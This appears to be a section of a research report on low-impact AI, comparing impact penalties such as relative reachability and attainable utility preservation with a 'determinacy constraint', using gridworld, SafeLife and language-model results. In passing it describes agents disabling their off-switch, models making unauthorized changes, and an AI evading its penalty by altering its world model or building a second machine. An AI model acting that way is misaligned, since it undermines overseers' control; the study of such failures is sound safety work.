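Researchers first tested these measures in gridworlds, small simulated worlds where an agent moves from square to square. In one built by Krakovna and colleagues, a restaurant's conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry customer while the agent walks to its own goal. In another, the agent gets a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it falls and breaks. In a third, taken from an earlier set of safety tests, a box blocks the agent's way. The agent can push it down into a corner, where it stays forever, or take a slightly longer path and push it to the right. Krakovna and colleagues tried every combination of the three baselines with three deviation measures, training each agent for 10,000 episodes and repeating the whole process 20 times.

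The penalty for making the baseline unreachable failed in the box world with every baseline. Even an agent that pushes the box to the right ends up on the wrong side of it and can't restore the starting position, so both paths get the maximum penalty. Agents with relative reachability or AUP pushed the box to the right. But with the starting state as the baseline, these agents took the sushi off the belt before the customer could eat it, and with the inaction baseline, most versions rescued the vase and then put it back where it would break. Both measures did well in all three worlds with the stepwise baseline.

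These results benefit from generous tuning. For each penalty in each world, the researchers tried eight strengths and kept the one that scored best on a hidden measure of what the designers really wanted. A good setting therefore existed, but nobody has such a measure for finding it outside a gridworld.

Turner and colleagues tested AUP in five gridworlds, using 30 randomly generated auxiliary reward functions. The agent had to avoid trapping a crate, bumping into a person, disabling its own off-switch, putting a rescued vase back on the conveyor belt, and stopping a pallet on its way to someone. An AUP agent that planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model of the world passed all five tests. An ordinary agent failed the first three, and an AUP agent that learned without a model failed the off-switch test. Relative reachability failed the off-switch and vase tests, but Turner and colleagues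 ran it with the inaction baseline and penalized only losses. They expect that it would pass all five tests with AUP's settings.

More surprisingly, five random goals were enough for AUP in the crate world. If goals were mostly unrelated, AUP should have needed an enormous number to include one that resembled "don't trap the crate". The result therefore supports the idea that ruining one thing tends to make many goals harder to achieve, at least in a world with a few dozen states.

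Relative reachability involves every pair of states, so calculating it exactly soon becomes impossible as worlds get larger. In 2020, Krakovna and colleagues tested the future-tasks version in a puzzle where boxes stand between the agent and some coins. With two boxes, an agent using the exact method caused no side effects, while an agent without a penalty trapped both boxes. With three boxes, the exact method ran out of memory, but estimating the values with a neural network worked on the puzzle and reduced the average number of trapped boxes from three to about one.

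### AUP in a larger world

*SafeLife 1.0* (2019) called avoiding side effects an unsolved problem and introduced a harder test, a game with billions of possible states played on the grid of the Game of Life. The agent earns points for building grey patterns or removing red cells, and it is surrounded by fragile green patterns that don't affect its reward. A separate side-effect score compares the final arrangement of the green cells with what it would have been if the game had run without the agent.

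A year later, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, tested AUP there. The game has billions of states, so the agent would take far too long to learn how well it could pursue random goals. Instead, they let it wander at random for 100,000 steps and used what it saw to train a network that compresses each view of the game into a single number. They used that number, whose meaning nobody had chosen, as the only auxiliary reward. The agent then spent a million steps learning how high it could push the number, and most of the remaining training on the real task, with a penalty for changing its ability to raise the number.

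| Task | Side effects, as a share of those without a penalty | Reward, compared with no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns | 28% | higher |
| Build patterns among more green cells | 63% | lower |
| Remove red cells | about 75% | about the same |
| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 39% | 11% higher |

They also tried a cruder penalty on every cell that differed from its starting state. It protected green cells better than AUP did in the removal task and in the task with more green cells, where little changes by itself. When new cells appeared at random, however, an agent with this penalty usually earned no reward.

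It isn't clear why AUP worked. It did well with one auxiliary reward but worse with four or eight, the reverse of what happened in the gridworlds. Turner and colleagues suspect that the penalty also happened to help the agent learn its main task. They tested the agents in the same game worlds used for training, usually sets of eight, and side effects tended to rise when the agents trained on more worlds. AUP still beat the agent without a penalty at every number of worlds they tried.

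### Agents built on language models

A language-model agent that handles someone's email has no list of possible states, and nobody can calculate how well it could pursue 30 random goals. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) keeps the form of AUP but replaces the *Q*-values with ratings from other models, called overseers. Each overseer *i* scores every action *a* available in state *s* as *q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*), and the penalty is Σᵢ |*q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) − *q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*₀)|, where *a*₀ is a cautious default action.

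They tested this in text adventures from MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark that records ethical violations such as stealing and deception. The model Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated about five options in each scene for how well they served the player. Five copies of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 rated the same options, each for a different concern, such as harm or honesty. The default was whichever option involved the fewest violations. The designers set a target for the rate of avoidable violations, and the program adjusted *λ* during play to meet it. These are the averages for one of the games, over ten runs of 100 steps:

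| Setting | Avoidable violations | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 |
| Target of 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 |
| Target of 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 |
| Target of 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 |
| Always take the default | 0% | 35.0 |

Rewards varied a lot between runs, so the small differences mean little, but the strictest target clearly lowered rewards. The result is also weaker evidence about AUP than the formula suggests. The overseers judge ethics directly, and the default is already the least harmful option, so the penalty contains much of the information about human values that AUP was meant to do without. The result is good evidence that several weak judges can restrain a stronger model when there is a safe option to compare with, but not that random goals would protect what the designers forgot.

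*Task Success Is Not Enough*, a benchmark of office tasks, tested no impact penalties, but it suggests how many unauthorized changes a good penalty would have to prevent. Models that were about equally good at the tasks differed widely in how often they made such changes. GPT-5.4 achieved the user's goal in 88.1% of runs and made an unauthorized change in 7.5%, while DeepSeek V3.2 achieved the goal in 87.6% and made an unauthorized change in 23.9%. Overall, unauthorized changes were about twice as common when the item to be edited belonged to a series or had related records in another program. The benchmark counts them by checking each change against a list of what the user allowed, so it needs no baseline or deviation measure, but somebody has to write a list for every task.

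Some working software also uses the idea of reversibility. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) mentions a guard called POLAR that blocks an agent's actions if they are hard to undo. It also describes labels that mark a software tool as read-only or destructive, though these are only advice to the agent. Such rules are easy to apply but run into the omelette problem, because an assistant whose job is to send emails must routinely take irreversible actions.

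### Chaotic effects

In many real settings, small causes grow into large differences. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023), a review of the field, gives the example of lifting a finger, which slightly disturbs the air. In time this changes the weather, which delays somebody's conception by a few seconds, so a different person is born. If an impact measure counts such effects, every action has an enormous impact. A high *λ* would then stop the AI from doing anything, and a low *λ* would allow real harm along with these incidental effects.

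Naiff and Goel address this problem by counting only effects that the AI can predict. This works for now, but Lindner and colleagues had already pointed out that a better predictor can trace more of each action's consequences, so the problem grows with the AI's ability. Lindner and colleagues also would not want to weaken the AI's predictions, because it needs them to avoid side effects.

A better answer may be to compare probabilities, an idea that Lindner and colleagues take from *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (2017), by Stuart Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein. Birds and traffic also disturb the air, and if we average over all such disturbances, the chance of a storm on a given day next year is almost the same whether or not the AI crosses the room. A plan to cause a hurricane would change that chance. In 2021, Lindner and colleagues knew of nobody who had turned this idea into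 a working measure.

Measures based on goals also have some protection, because a change such as rain on Tuesday instead of Wednesday leaves most goals as achievable as before. The SafeLife task in which new cells appear at random gives this a little support, since AUP did well there and the penalty on changed cells failed. However, that penalty also used the starting state as its baseline, which may account for part of the failure.

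Some effects are predictable but don't matter. Naiff and Goel repeat Armstrong's example of an AI that predicts its actions will tilt the Earth's balance very slightly and, over a billion years, shift the orbits of the planets. Killing everyone on Earth would be trivial in comparison if impact were measured by the mass that moves. Averaging can't remove this effect, so the measure needs some information about which changes people care about.

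### Poison and oxygen

Lindner and colleagues make the same point with a chemical plant run by an AI. The AI is rewarded for output and penalized for the mass of waste it releases compared with an idle plant. Suppose one process releases 10 kilograms of poison an hour and another, equally productive, releases 100 kilograms of oxygen. The AI will choose the poison at any *λ* above zero, unless *λ* is so high that it shuts the plant down. The same penalty would discourage a welcome side effect, such as removing carbon dioxide from the air for free.

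The value-difference form allows a repair. If the designers add the goal of keeping fish alive in the river, poison becomes expensive and oxygen stays cheap. But they have to know that fish matter and that this process threatens them, which brings back the job of listing what they care about. Random goals might not help either. AUP measures what the AI itself could still achieve, and a machine may work just as well beside a poisoned river. (For the same reason, Naiff and Goel warn, an AI might get round a penalty on its own gains by building a second machine, whose abilities don't count.)

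Naiff and Goel think that the information needed to measure impact is easier to learn than human values as a whole. People who disagree about whether an invasion is good can agree that it is a big change, and a cautious designer could treat a change as large if anyone would call it large. Wrongly treating a change as large only makes the AI less useful. The measure can also track things that nobody values for themselves. For example, few people need the moon itself, but removing it would affect many things they do need.

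This reply seems fair for the plant, where a chemist could tell the AI's designers which waste is dangerous. It is weaker for plans that nobody can follow, which were the reason for wanting a penalty. People can't say how large a change is if they don't understand what has changed.

### Choosing lambda

In the vase example, AUP's average change gives the right behaviour only for *λ* between 7.5 and 15. Below that range the robot breaks the vase, and above it the robot stays by the door. Penalising only losses widens the range to between 7.5 and 30, because the robot is no longer penalised for being closer to the window. If the detour took one more step and earned 3 points instead of 4, AUP's range would disappear.

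The obvious way to set *λ* is to start with a very high value and lower it until the AI does something useful. In the gridworlds of Turner and colleagues, any *λ* above 1 is high enough to start with, because the agent never finishes. Reaching the goal ends the episode, after which the agent can't pursue any auxiliary goal, so the penalty equals the scale and the agent's reward for finishing is 1 − *λ*. In SafeLife, agents stopped moving once *λ* was high enough.

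Lindner and colleagues object that the steps may be too large. Suppose the designers of the delivery robot try 26, then 16, then 6. The robot stays put in the first two trials, so they have no warning before it breaks the vase in the third. Smaller steps would help here, but nobody knows beforehand how small they have to be.

Naiff and Goel argue that people may not notice when they have set *λ* too low. The harm may be years away, and the AI may foresee it when its designers don't. They compare this to the problem of eliciting latent knowledge. Choosing a safe *λ* may therefore still require a reporter.

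Overman and Bayati avoid choosing *λ* in advance. After each step, their program adds *η*(*ℓ* − *α*) to it, where *ℓ* is the harm just observed, *α* is the target rate and *η* sets the size of the adjustment. With the values from their game, *η* = 0.1 and *α* = 0.1, a step without an avoidable violation lowers *λ* by 0.01, and a step with one raises it by 0.09. These changes cancel out when about one step in ten involves a violation. Overman and Bayati prove that the average harm can't stay above the target in the long run, provided that the default action is always safe and the program can measure the harm that each step causes. But the program has to let some harm happen to find the right level, and they acknowledge that it doesn't suit very rare catastrophes. *λ* has to be right from the start if a single mistake could be catastrophic.

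### Hopes and doubts

In 2020, after the SafeLife results, Turner and colleagues expected AUP to keep scaling to useful applications. A year later, Lindner and colleagues called impact penalties promising but thought that tasks needing constant control, such as driving, would have to wait for a better baseline. In 2023, Naiff and Goel still saw a promising path, at least for the medium term, though they found it hard even to define low impact. They also worried that because an AI judges its impact with its own model of the world, it could lower the penalty by changing the model, a problem that researchers had barely studied.

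Sceptics doubt that any impact measure that uses no information about human values can prevent every catastrophe and still let the AI do useful work. The chemical plant example supports this doubt, because a penalty on the mass of waste can stop the poison only by shutting down the plant.

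## Is the determinacy constraint an impact measure in disguise?

The determinacy constraint tells the AI to stay inside *D*, the set of worlds in which every protected question has a definite answer. To turn it into an impact measure, it seems that we only need a distance from the baseline that is zero inside *D* and enormous outside it:

*d*(*w*, *b*) = 0 if *w* is in *D*, and *N* if it is not

Here *w* is the course of events a plan leads to, *b* is the baseline, and *N* is a very large number. If we put this *d* into the general formula of Lindner and colleagues, a planner that maximizes its score will avoid worlds outside *D*.

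The fit isn't quite exact when the planner is uncertain of the result, because a plan's expected penalty is then *λN* times its probability of leaving *D*. Suppose *λ* is 1, the task is worth between 0 and 100 points, and *N* is a million. Gaining all 100 points would justify an extra risk of up to 1 in 10,000, and gaining one point would justify up to 1 in a million. The constraint instead has a fixed limit *ε*, and risk below that limit carries no penalty. We can remove this difference by applying the penalty to whole plans, and setting it to *N* whenever a plan's probability of leaving *D* is above *ε*.

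Penalties often stand in for constraints in this way. Lindner and colleagues point out that *λ* can be read as the penalty strength at which a penalized planner and a constrained planner make the same choice. *Safe Value Functions* (2021) proves that, under its assumptions, control problems with failure states have a finite penalty above which every optimal policy is safe. That penalty may have to be extremely large if the planner gives little weight to distant steps. For example, a planner that values each step 10% less than the one before gives a failure 50 steps away about 0.5% of its full weight, so the penalty has to be about 200 times larger to make up for it.

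The constraint and the formula still differ in one case. If every available plan, including doing nothing, is likely to leave *D*, the constraint forbids them all, while the formula still picks whichever plan scores best. But this case is rare, and someone who thinks the constraint is an impact measure could reasonably consider the difference minor.

### Why the fit proves little

The baseline *b* appears on the left side of the definition of *d* above but not on the right, so the penalty does not depend on what would have happened without the AI. The general formula includes a baseline but does not require *d* to use it.

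With no restriction on *d*, in fact, we can write any reward function in this form. Let *R*\* be the reward we want the AI to end up with, and set

*d*(*w*, *b*) = (*R*₀(*w*) − *R*\*(*w*) + *C*) / *λ*

where *C* is a constant large enough to keep *d* from going below zero. When we subtract *λd* from *R*₀, the original reward cancels out and leaves *R*\* − *C*, which ranks all plans exactly as *R*\* does. If *R*\* counts paperclips, the AI will turn everything it can into paperclips, and its reward will still have the form of a task reward minus an impact penalty.

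Moral philosophers have debated a very similar trick. Consequentialism is the view that an act is right if and only if no alternative has a better outcome. Critics offer counterexamples, such as a judge who convicts an innocent man to prevent a riot. A consequentialist can reply that the conviction is itself part of the outcome and makes it worse. James Dreier generalized this reply by building whatever matters in a rival theory into the consequences. If the rival theory forbids breaking promises under any circumstances, a broken promise becomes a consequence so bad that no amount of other good can outweigh it. This is the same move as setting *d* to an enormous number outside *D*.

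If the recipe always works, it seems to make consequentialism empty. *Consequentialize This* (Brown 2011) compares the rewriting to a painter who is hired to paint a red house blue and instead builds a blue replica next door, leaving the original red. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* gives an example in which the rewriting changes a theory's explanation of why acts are wrong. In the original theory, acts are right when they accord with God's will, and God wills us to keep the Ten Commandments. A consequentialist can match all its verdicts by ranking outcomes in which the agent breaks a commandment below those in which the agent doesn't. But in the consequentialist version, lying is wrong because its outcome ranks lower rather than because God forbids it.

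Brown thinks that the rewriting can be legitimate, but only within limits. He insists that any version of consequentialism must at least make sense as a way of spelling out the slogan "Maximize the good", and he proves that this comes down to three conditions:

- The same outcomes are right for everyone who faces the same choice.
- Every choice includes at least one right option.
- If one outcome is right and another is wrong in some choice, the second can't become right in a different choice where the first is still available.

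Some familiar theories break these conditions. Suppose an act is right if it produces at least 80% as much well-being as every alternative. If three options produce 100, 80 and 120 units of well-being, the threshold is 96, so the first option is right and the second is wrong. If we replace the 120 with a 60, the threshold falls to 80 and the first two options are both right. No single ranking of outcomes gives these verdicts. *Consequentializing and Its Consequences* lists several philosophers, including Dreier, who disagree with Brown and hold that any plausible theory can be rewritten as a consequentialist one. Consequentializers often do this by loosening the idea of a ranking, for instance by letting each person have their own.

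Brown's method is useful here even if he is wrong about ethics. To tell whether the determinacy constraint is an impact measure, we need a minimal requirement that every impact measure must meet.

### Zero at the baseline

Naiff and Goel observe that low impact is comparative by its very nature, because an action has a low impact if it makes little difference to what would otherwise have happened. This suggests a modest requirement. The penalty should never be negative, and it should be zero when the actual course of events is the baseline itself:

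*d*(*b*, *b*) = 0

The penalty may be zero in other cases too. Relative reachability, for example, is zero whenever every state is at least as easy to reach as from the baseline. Attainable utility preservation also meets the requirement, since it penalizes changes in the AI's ability to pursue each auxiliary goal relative to doing nothing, so the penalty for doing nothing is zero.

If we make the comparison once, at the end of the plan, this modest requirement ensures that following the baseline earns *R*₀(*b*) with nothing subtracted, and any other plan earns at most its own *R*₀. The AI therefore has a reason to depart from the baseline only if another plan earns more of the designers' own reward, and the penalty can outweigh even that reason. The paperclip version of *d* fails the requirement, because it penalizes the AI for leaving the world as it was.

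Krakovna and colleagues gave a related test in 2020. They remove the task reward, leaving only the side-effects term, and check whether any policy scores better than the baseline policy. If one does, the term gives the AI an incentive to interfere. Their uncorrected bonus for future tasks fails this test in a world with two states. The baseline policy moves the agent from the first state to the second, but under most ways of choosing the future task, the agent scores better by staying in the first. They prove that their corrected bonus, which gives no credit for doing better than the baseline, passes the test in every world without randomness.

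The absolute version of the determinacy constraint fails the requirement, by an argument made for this report. Suppose one of the protected questions would lose its answer even if the AI did nothing. Then the baseline *b* lies outside *D*. The absolute version depends only on the resulting world, so *d*(*b*, *b*) is *N*, which isn't zero.

This could happen quite easily. Suppose the list includes the question "is this person alive?" for each of a town's 100,000 residents, and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of being on a ventilator, with a brain that has permanently stopped working, on the day we check. The chance that at least one resident is in this condition is about 63%, so an AI that runs the town's parcel deliveries would face an average penalty of 0.63*N* for switching itself off. Under the strict form of the constraint, it would have no permitted plan unless it could affect the ventilators.

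The designers could solve this problem by adopting the legal definition of death. But they can't solve every such problem that other people, companies and AIs might cause. If a clinic is about to start scanning volunteers and running them as programs, the baseline leaves *D* again.

The requirement also affects what happens when designers increase the penalty's strength, *λ*. Overman and Bayati prove that in their system, where the default action always has a penalty of zero, a large enough *λ* makes the agent take the default action every time. This is why a high *λ* is a cautious setting for an impact measure. With the absolute version, a high *λ* makes the AI do whatever keeps the questions determinate, which may be something drastic if the default leaves *D*.

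If the baseline is sure to stay inside *D*, the absolute version meets the requirement and would work as an impact measure, though only for one kind of impact. However, Mark Xu wanted narrow questions because he thought the world might become strange faster than people can follow. Much of that strangeness may come from sources other than the AI.

The absolute version also does not penalize enormous changes inside *D*. An AI could drain a sea, or move everyone in Europe to another continent, while each person remained clearly alive and clearly the same person. This matters less for whether the constraint is an impact measure, because every impact measure leaves some changes unpenalized. Relative reachability, for example, does not penalize any change that leaves the agent's options as good as before. The absolute version differs from an impact measure in that it can penalize an AI for changing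 nothing.

Brown's third condition separates the two constraints in the same way, if we treat outcomes as final arrangements and leave out their history. An impact measure with an inaction baseline counts an untouched dish of sushi as a deviation if a customer was about to eat it, and an empty dish as a deviation if nobody was hungry. Its ranking of the two arrangements therefore depends on what would have happened anyway, much as the option worth 80 was right or wrong depending on what else was available. The absolute version's ranking never depends on this. It ranks the two arrangements equally in both cases because both lie inside *D*.

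### A version that passes

We can build a determinacy constraint that does meet the requirement by bringing the baseline back. The construction here uses the value-difference form, which compares how much of each source of value remains. In this case, each source of value is a question, and its value is how determinately the world settles it. Let *p* be the share of admissible sharpenings on which the answer to question *q* is "yes", and let

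*V*_q(*w*) = |2*p* − 1|

This is 1 if all the sharpenings agree, whether on "yes" or on "no", and 0 if they are evenly split. The penalty counts only losses:

*d*(*w*, *b*) = Σ_q *weight*_q · max(*V*_q(*b*) − *V*_q(*w*), 0)

If *w* is the same as *b*, every term is zero, so the relative version is a true impact measure. It has the same form as relative reachability, with questions in place of states.

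The earlier example had three sharpenings of "is she alive?", based on her body, her brain, and her memories and character. The patient on the ventilator and the woman who survives only as a program each count as alive on one of the three, so *V* is 0.33 for both. *V* is 1 for a woman asleep at home and for a woman who has died in a fire.

| Without the AI | Under the plan | Relative penalty | Absolute version |
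|---|---|---|---|
| Asleep at home | Survives only as a program | 0.67 | Penalizes |
| Asleep at home | Dead | 0 | No penalty |
| On the ventilator | On the ventilator | 0 | Penalizes |
| On the ventilator | Survives only as a program | 0 | Penalizes |
| Dead | On the ventilator | 0.67 | Penalizes |

In the third row the AI has changed nothing, but only the relative version allows this. The fourth row is more worrying. The plan does something very strange to the patient, but the relative version allows it because her condition would have been just as unclear without the plan. Both versions allow killing the woman in the second row.

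When the future is uncertain, we should average *V* over the possible courses of events before comparing. Otherwise, if a delivery van slightly changes the traffic, Anna might have a stroke instead of Ben, and the AI would be penalized for Anna's. If the van doesn't change either person's chance of a stroke, the averages are the same and there is no penalty.

Designers who are unsure about a sharpening can safely include it under the absolute version, but not under the relative version, because an added sharpening can make the baseline less determinate. Suppose they add an eccentric sharpening on which a person is alive only while awake. Whether the woman asleep at home is alive becomes less determinate, so there is less determinacy to lose when she is replaced. With four sharpenings, her *V* is 0.5. If the program that replaces her counts as awake, its *V* is 0, so the penalty falls from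 0.67 to 0.5. With a cruder *V*, equal to 1 when all the sharpenings agree and 0 otherwise, the penalty would fall from 1 to 0. A bad sharpening can therefore reduce or remove a plan's penalty, so the designers have to be careful about what they include as well as what they leave out.

Existing methods could use a score like this with little change. Overman and Bayati let an overseer be any function that assigns a number to each action, so one overseer could rate how determinate the protected questions would remain. But their penalty counts changes in both directions, so curing the patient on the ventilator would also count as a deviation from leaving her there.

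The absolute version better fits what Christiano and colleagues wrote. Their warning sign is that it has become ambiguous whether people are alive and well, and they don't ask whether the AI caused the ambiguity. They also refuse to use the default as a guide to which conditions are good for people, because it may include other sophisticated agents who are manipulating those people. The relative version would allow a world in which everyone's survival was in doubt, as long as the AI hadn't added to the doubt, but the chain of future selves in Christiano and colleagues' proposal would still break in that world.

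So the determinacy constraint is an impact measure only in its relative version, which gives up much of the reason for wanting it.

### Twenty billion questions

An older proposal, "Twenty billion questions", looks even more like the determinacy constraint, including in its name. *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* suggests describing the world with a vast list of varied facts. Armstrong and Levinstein's examples include the air pressure in Dhaka, the night-time brightness of the South Pole, the rotation speed of Jupiter's moon Io, and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. An AI that seized control of the world would presumably affect at least some of these, and with billions of them it would struggle to find a harmful plan that affected none.

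For a baseline, they imagine that the signal that switches on the AI has to pass along a wire through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it. Let *X* be the event that the signal gets through and ¬*X* the event that it doesn't. For any world *w*, let *V*_w be the list of values that all the variables take in it. The penalty is

*R* = max_w |*P*(*V*_w | *X*) − *P*(*V*_w | ¬*X*)|

We take every possible combination of values, compare its probability when the AI is on to its probability when the AI is off, and keep the largest difference. The AI's own electricity use can't be on the list, because it would reveal whether the AI was on. A whole county's electricity use could be, if the AI's share is too small to distinguish from normal variation.

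*R* is zero if switching on the AI leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so it is a true impact measure. This depends on its use of probabilities. Naiff and Goel restate the proposal as a distance between two lists of numbers, one for the actual world and one for the baseline, and give the average of the largest gap as an example. Taken literally, that example fails the requirement, because the weather on two ordinary days differs even if the AI does nothing. Suppose temperature is the only variable, it follows a bell curve, and the actual and baseline days vary independently. The average gap is then about 1.13 standard deviations. An AI that held the temperature at its seasonal average would reduce the average gap to about 0.80, so it would get a smaller penalty for controlling the weather than for leaving it alone.

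Armstrong and Levinstein's formula has a different weakness, which gets worse as the list of variables gets longer. Suppose there are 100 yes-or-no variables that behave like fair coins when the AI is off, and the AI forces 50 of them to "yes". Every combination of values has a probability below one in a quadrillion, whether the AI is on or off. The largest difference is therefore close to zero, even though the AI has taken control of half the variables. Adding up the differences over all the combinations would reveal the change, and Armstrong and Levinstein say that softer versions of their formula could work.

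These flaws can be repaired without changing the basic idea. The deeper contrast with the determinacy constraint is in what the variables have to mean. Armstrong and Levinstein say that the closing numbers of the Shanghai exchange could be defined as the output of a particular wire. They accept that in a world without a stock exchange, the wire might carry noise or nothing at all. If the AI abolishes the exchange, the wire goes blank when the AI is on and carries numbers when the AI is off, and this difference is enough to trigger the penalty. They contrast this with approaches in which designers have to define their terms correctly. Their own variables only have to be numerous enough to constrain the AI.

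The determinacy constraint aims to prevent the loss of meaning itself. Suppose an AI dissolves the exchange and has a program send invented but realistic prices down the wire. This one variable would show no change, but the question "did the exchange close higher today?" would no longer have an answer, because the exchange would no longer exist. Armstrong and Levinstein would rely on other variables to register the change. A determinacy constraint with this question on its list would forbid the change directly, provided a reporter could tell real trading from a convincing imitation.

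(Lindner and colleagues credit *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* with stressing that the description of the world should be "semantically meaningful", which seems to conflict with the remark about the wire. The two fit together if we separate choosing the variables from using them. Designers should choose quantities on a human scale, such as prices, and leave out the positions of atoms. After that, the variables don't have to go on meaning what they meant.)

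We can also connect the two proposals exactly. Suppose the variables are the protected questions, and each has three possible values: "yes", "no" and "unsettled". Armstrong and Levinstein's penalty would then discourage the AI from changing anyone from clearly alive to clearly dead, because it discourages every shift in the probabilities. If we merge "yes" and "no" into a single value, "settled", the penalty no longer covers that change. It covers only changes in whether a question has an answer. If we also ignore gains in determinacy, the penalty is in effect the relative version of the determinacy constraint.

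### Judging plans and doing without judgment

Throwing away the answers makes sense only if someone else will look at them, as people do in the scheme of Christiano and colleagues. Throwing them away would be strange if the constraint had to keep people safe by itself.

Armstrong and Levinstein start from the opposite assumption, that we can't define in advance the harms we want an AI to avoid, so they look for a restriction that works without anyone recognizing the harm. They suggest sealing the AI in a box so that people can't see whether it is on, since their reactions would be an impact. Naiff and Goel illustrate the same idea with a puzzle by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which an AI has to put two strawberries, identical down to their cells, on a plate and do nothing else. Low impact is meant to ensure the "do nothing else" part. Christiano and colleagues also discuss a strawberry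 made from scratch, but they want people to be able to ask how it got there.

An impact measure has to rely partly on human judgment if the AI is to be useful. Armstrong and Levinstein describe one way to get work out of a low-impact AI, which is to exempt a single message from the penalty. The AI can then give advice, while the penalty blocks its other routes to influence. But they warn that the message can still be very dangerous, because the penalty no longer covers it. Whoever reads the message has to work out what would happen if they followed the advice. They can do this only if their questions about the outcome still have answers and a reporter answers them truthfully.

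## Which plans does one constraint allow and the other forbid?

Whether either constraint allows a plan depends on the settings its designers choose. For the determinacy constraint, we assume that the protected questions are "Is she alive?" for every person and pet now living, and that without the AI none of the answers would be in doubt. The absolute and relative versions then forbid the same plans. For the impact measure, we assume attainable utility preservation (AUP) with many varied auxiliary goals.

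| Plan | Determinacy constraint | AUP | What the verdicts depend on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear a large forest | Allows | Forbids | Whether some auxiliary goals need the trees or the land |
| Kill everyone | Allows | Forbids | Whether the AI's own abilities change |
| Put dying patients on ventilators | Forbids | Allows | Which senses of "alive" the designers admit |
| Put idle machines in people's neurons | Allows | Forbids | Whether the AI can operate the machines |
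| Turn a pet dog into its mirror image | Allows | Allows | Whether the list also asks if the dog is healthy |
| Gather resources and leave daily life untouched | Allows | Forbids | How patient the AI is, and who holds the resources |

AUP never rules a plan out completely, because a large enough reward can outweigh any penalty. "Forbids" in its column therefore means the penalty would be large. Under the determinacy constraint, "allows" means only that the plan reaches the people who question the reporter, and they may still reject it.

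### Large changes with clear answers

Suppose a planner wants to clear a forest to build a solar farm. Everyone nearby stays clearly alive, so the determinacy constraint allows it. Adding "Is there a forest in this valley?" to the constraint's list of questions would not save the trees, because the answer after the clearing would be a definite "no". Adding the question might even make things worse, because if the planner cut down only nine trees in ten, people could disagree about whether the rest still made a forest. The constraint would then forbid the partial clearing but allow the complete one.

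AUP discourages clearing the forest if some auxiliary goals need trees, such as building log cabins or photographing woodpeckers. How strongly it does so depends on how quickly the AI discounts the future. If the forest takes 80 years to grow back and the AI values each year 1% less than the one before, a goal that has to wait for new trees keeps about 45% of its value. If the AI discounts by 1% per day instead, the goal keeps almost none of its value. If all the auxiliary goals concern factory work, AUP doesn't penalize the AI for losing the trees, only for gaining land to build on.

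Killing everyone also leaves every question with a clear answer, "no", so under the determinacy constraint only people's refusal would stop the plan. AUP penalizes it directly, because it makes goals that involve people impossible and goals that people might have interfered with easier. For a single goal, the disadvantage of losing the engineers who run the power stations might cancel the advantage of having nobody left to switch the AI off, but this is unlikely for every goal in a varied set.

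Relative reachability also penalizes the killing, but it weights the deaths strangely. If we describe the world only by who is alive, the first death adds a penalty of 0.5, and all the others together add at most another 0.5, as with the ten vases.

### The ventilator and the meaning of "dead"

In medicine, a small change once left an important question without an answer. In 1952, a polio epidemic in Copenhagen left hundreds of people unable to breathe properly, and the Blegdam Hospital had only a few machines to help them. The anaesthetist Bjørn Ibsen showed that a tube in the windpipe and a rubber bag could keep these patients alive. Medical students squeezed the bags in shifts, as the hospital's chief physician, H. C. A. Lassen, reported the next year in *The Lancet*. Mechanical ventilators soon replaced the students.

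Before ventilators, someone whose whole brain stopped working also stopped breathing, and the heart failed within minutes, so nobody had to say which of these events was death. In *Le coma dépassé* (roughly "a state beyond coma"), published in 1959, the French doctors Pierre Mollaret and Maurice Goulon described 23 patients whose hearts were still beating but who had no reflexes, no breathing of their own and no detectable electrical activity in the brain.

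A committee at Harvard Medical School, led by the anaesthetist Henry Beecher, proposed an answer in *A Definition of Irreversible Coma* (1968). Doctors could declare such a patient dead if she did not respond to anything, had no reflexes, and did not breathe during three minutes off the ventilator. A flat recording of the brain's electrical activity would confirm the finding, and doctors had to repeat all the tests at least a day later. The committee's stated reasons for a new definition were practical. Patients with no hope of recovery burdened their families and hospitals short of beds, and the old definition caused disputes when surgeons wanted organs for transplants.

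Most American states later wrote a similar standard into law, but not everyone accepted it. In December 2013, doctors in California declared a 13-year-old girl, Jahi McMath, dead by the brain criterion. Her family moved her to New Jersey, where the law lets families reject that criterion on religious grounds. She stayed on a ventilator and was legally alive there until 2018, while still legally dead in California.

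Suppose a planning AI had proposed the ventilator to a hospital in 1952, and that one in fifty ventilated patients would end up with a beating heart and a brain that had permanently stopped. Among 200 such patients, the chance of at least one case is about 98%, so a determinacy constraint with a low limit forbids the plan. The constraint would have kept a few patients out of this unclear condition, but many others would have died without ventilators.

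This assumes that the designers had thought of the brain as a possible test of life. In 1952 they might well have written down only the traditional test, under which a person is alive as long as her heart beats and her blood circulates. By that test every ventilated patient is clearly alive, so the constraint allows the plan. The ventilator worked as intended and made people notice a second meaning of "alive", which is an example of Waismann's open texture. A constraint written with the concepts of 1952 would not have warned the designers that this could happen.

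AUP would hardly have penalized the ventilator. If the hospital's AI has auxiliary goals such as stocking the pharmacy or planting the garden, putting a patient on a ventilator barely changes its ability to achieve them. The penalty would rise if the AI could switch the ventilators off, since it could use that power to pressure the staff and the patients' families, but the designers could leave the switches to the nurses. AUP produces the better result here, but its penalty doesn't depend on whether patients benefit, so it would treat the ventilator the same way if none of them ever recovered.

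The history also complicates the argument that people should have time to think before an AI puts anyone into an unclear condition. Doctors and lawyers thought hard about the brain's role in death because ventilated patients already existed. If a planner had prevented such cases, people would have had little reason to think about the question, even with plenty of time to do so.

### Machines in neurons

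Christiano and colleagues describe a change that would be much harder to notice. Somebody has filled Bob's neurons with tiny machines. Alice asks Bob to pick a number from 1 to 10, and he picks 7 because one of the machines slightly altered the electrical field in a neuron. Alice would not have expected any explanation except chance, so Christiano and colleagues accept "chance" as the reporter's answer. They treat her ignorance of the machines like her ignorance of the detailed chemistry of neurons.

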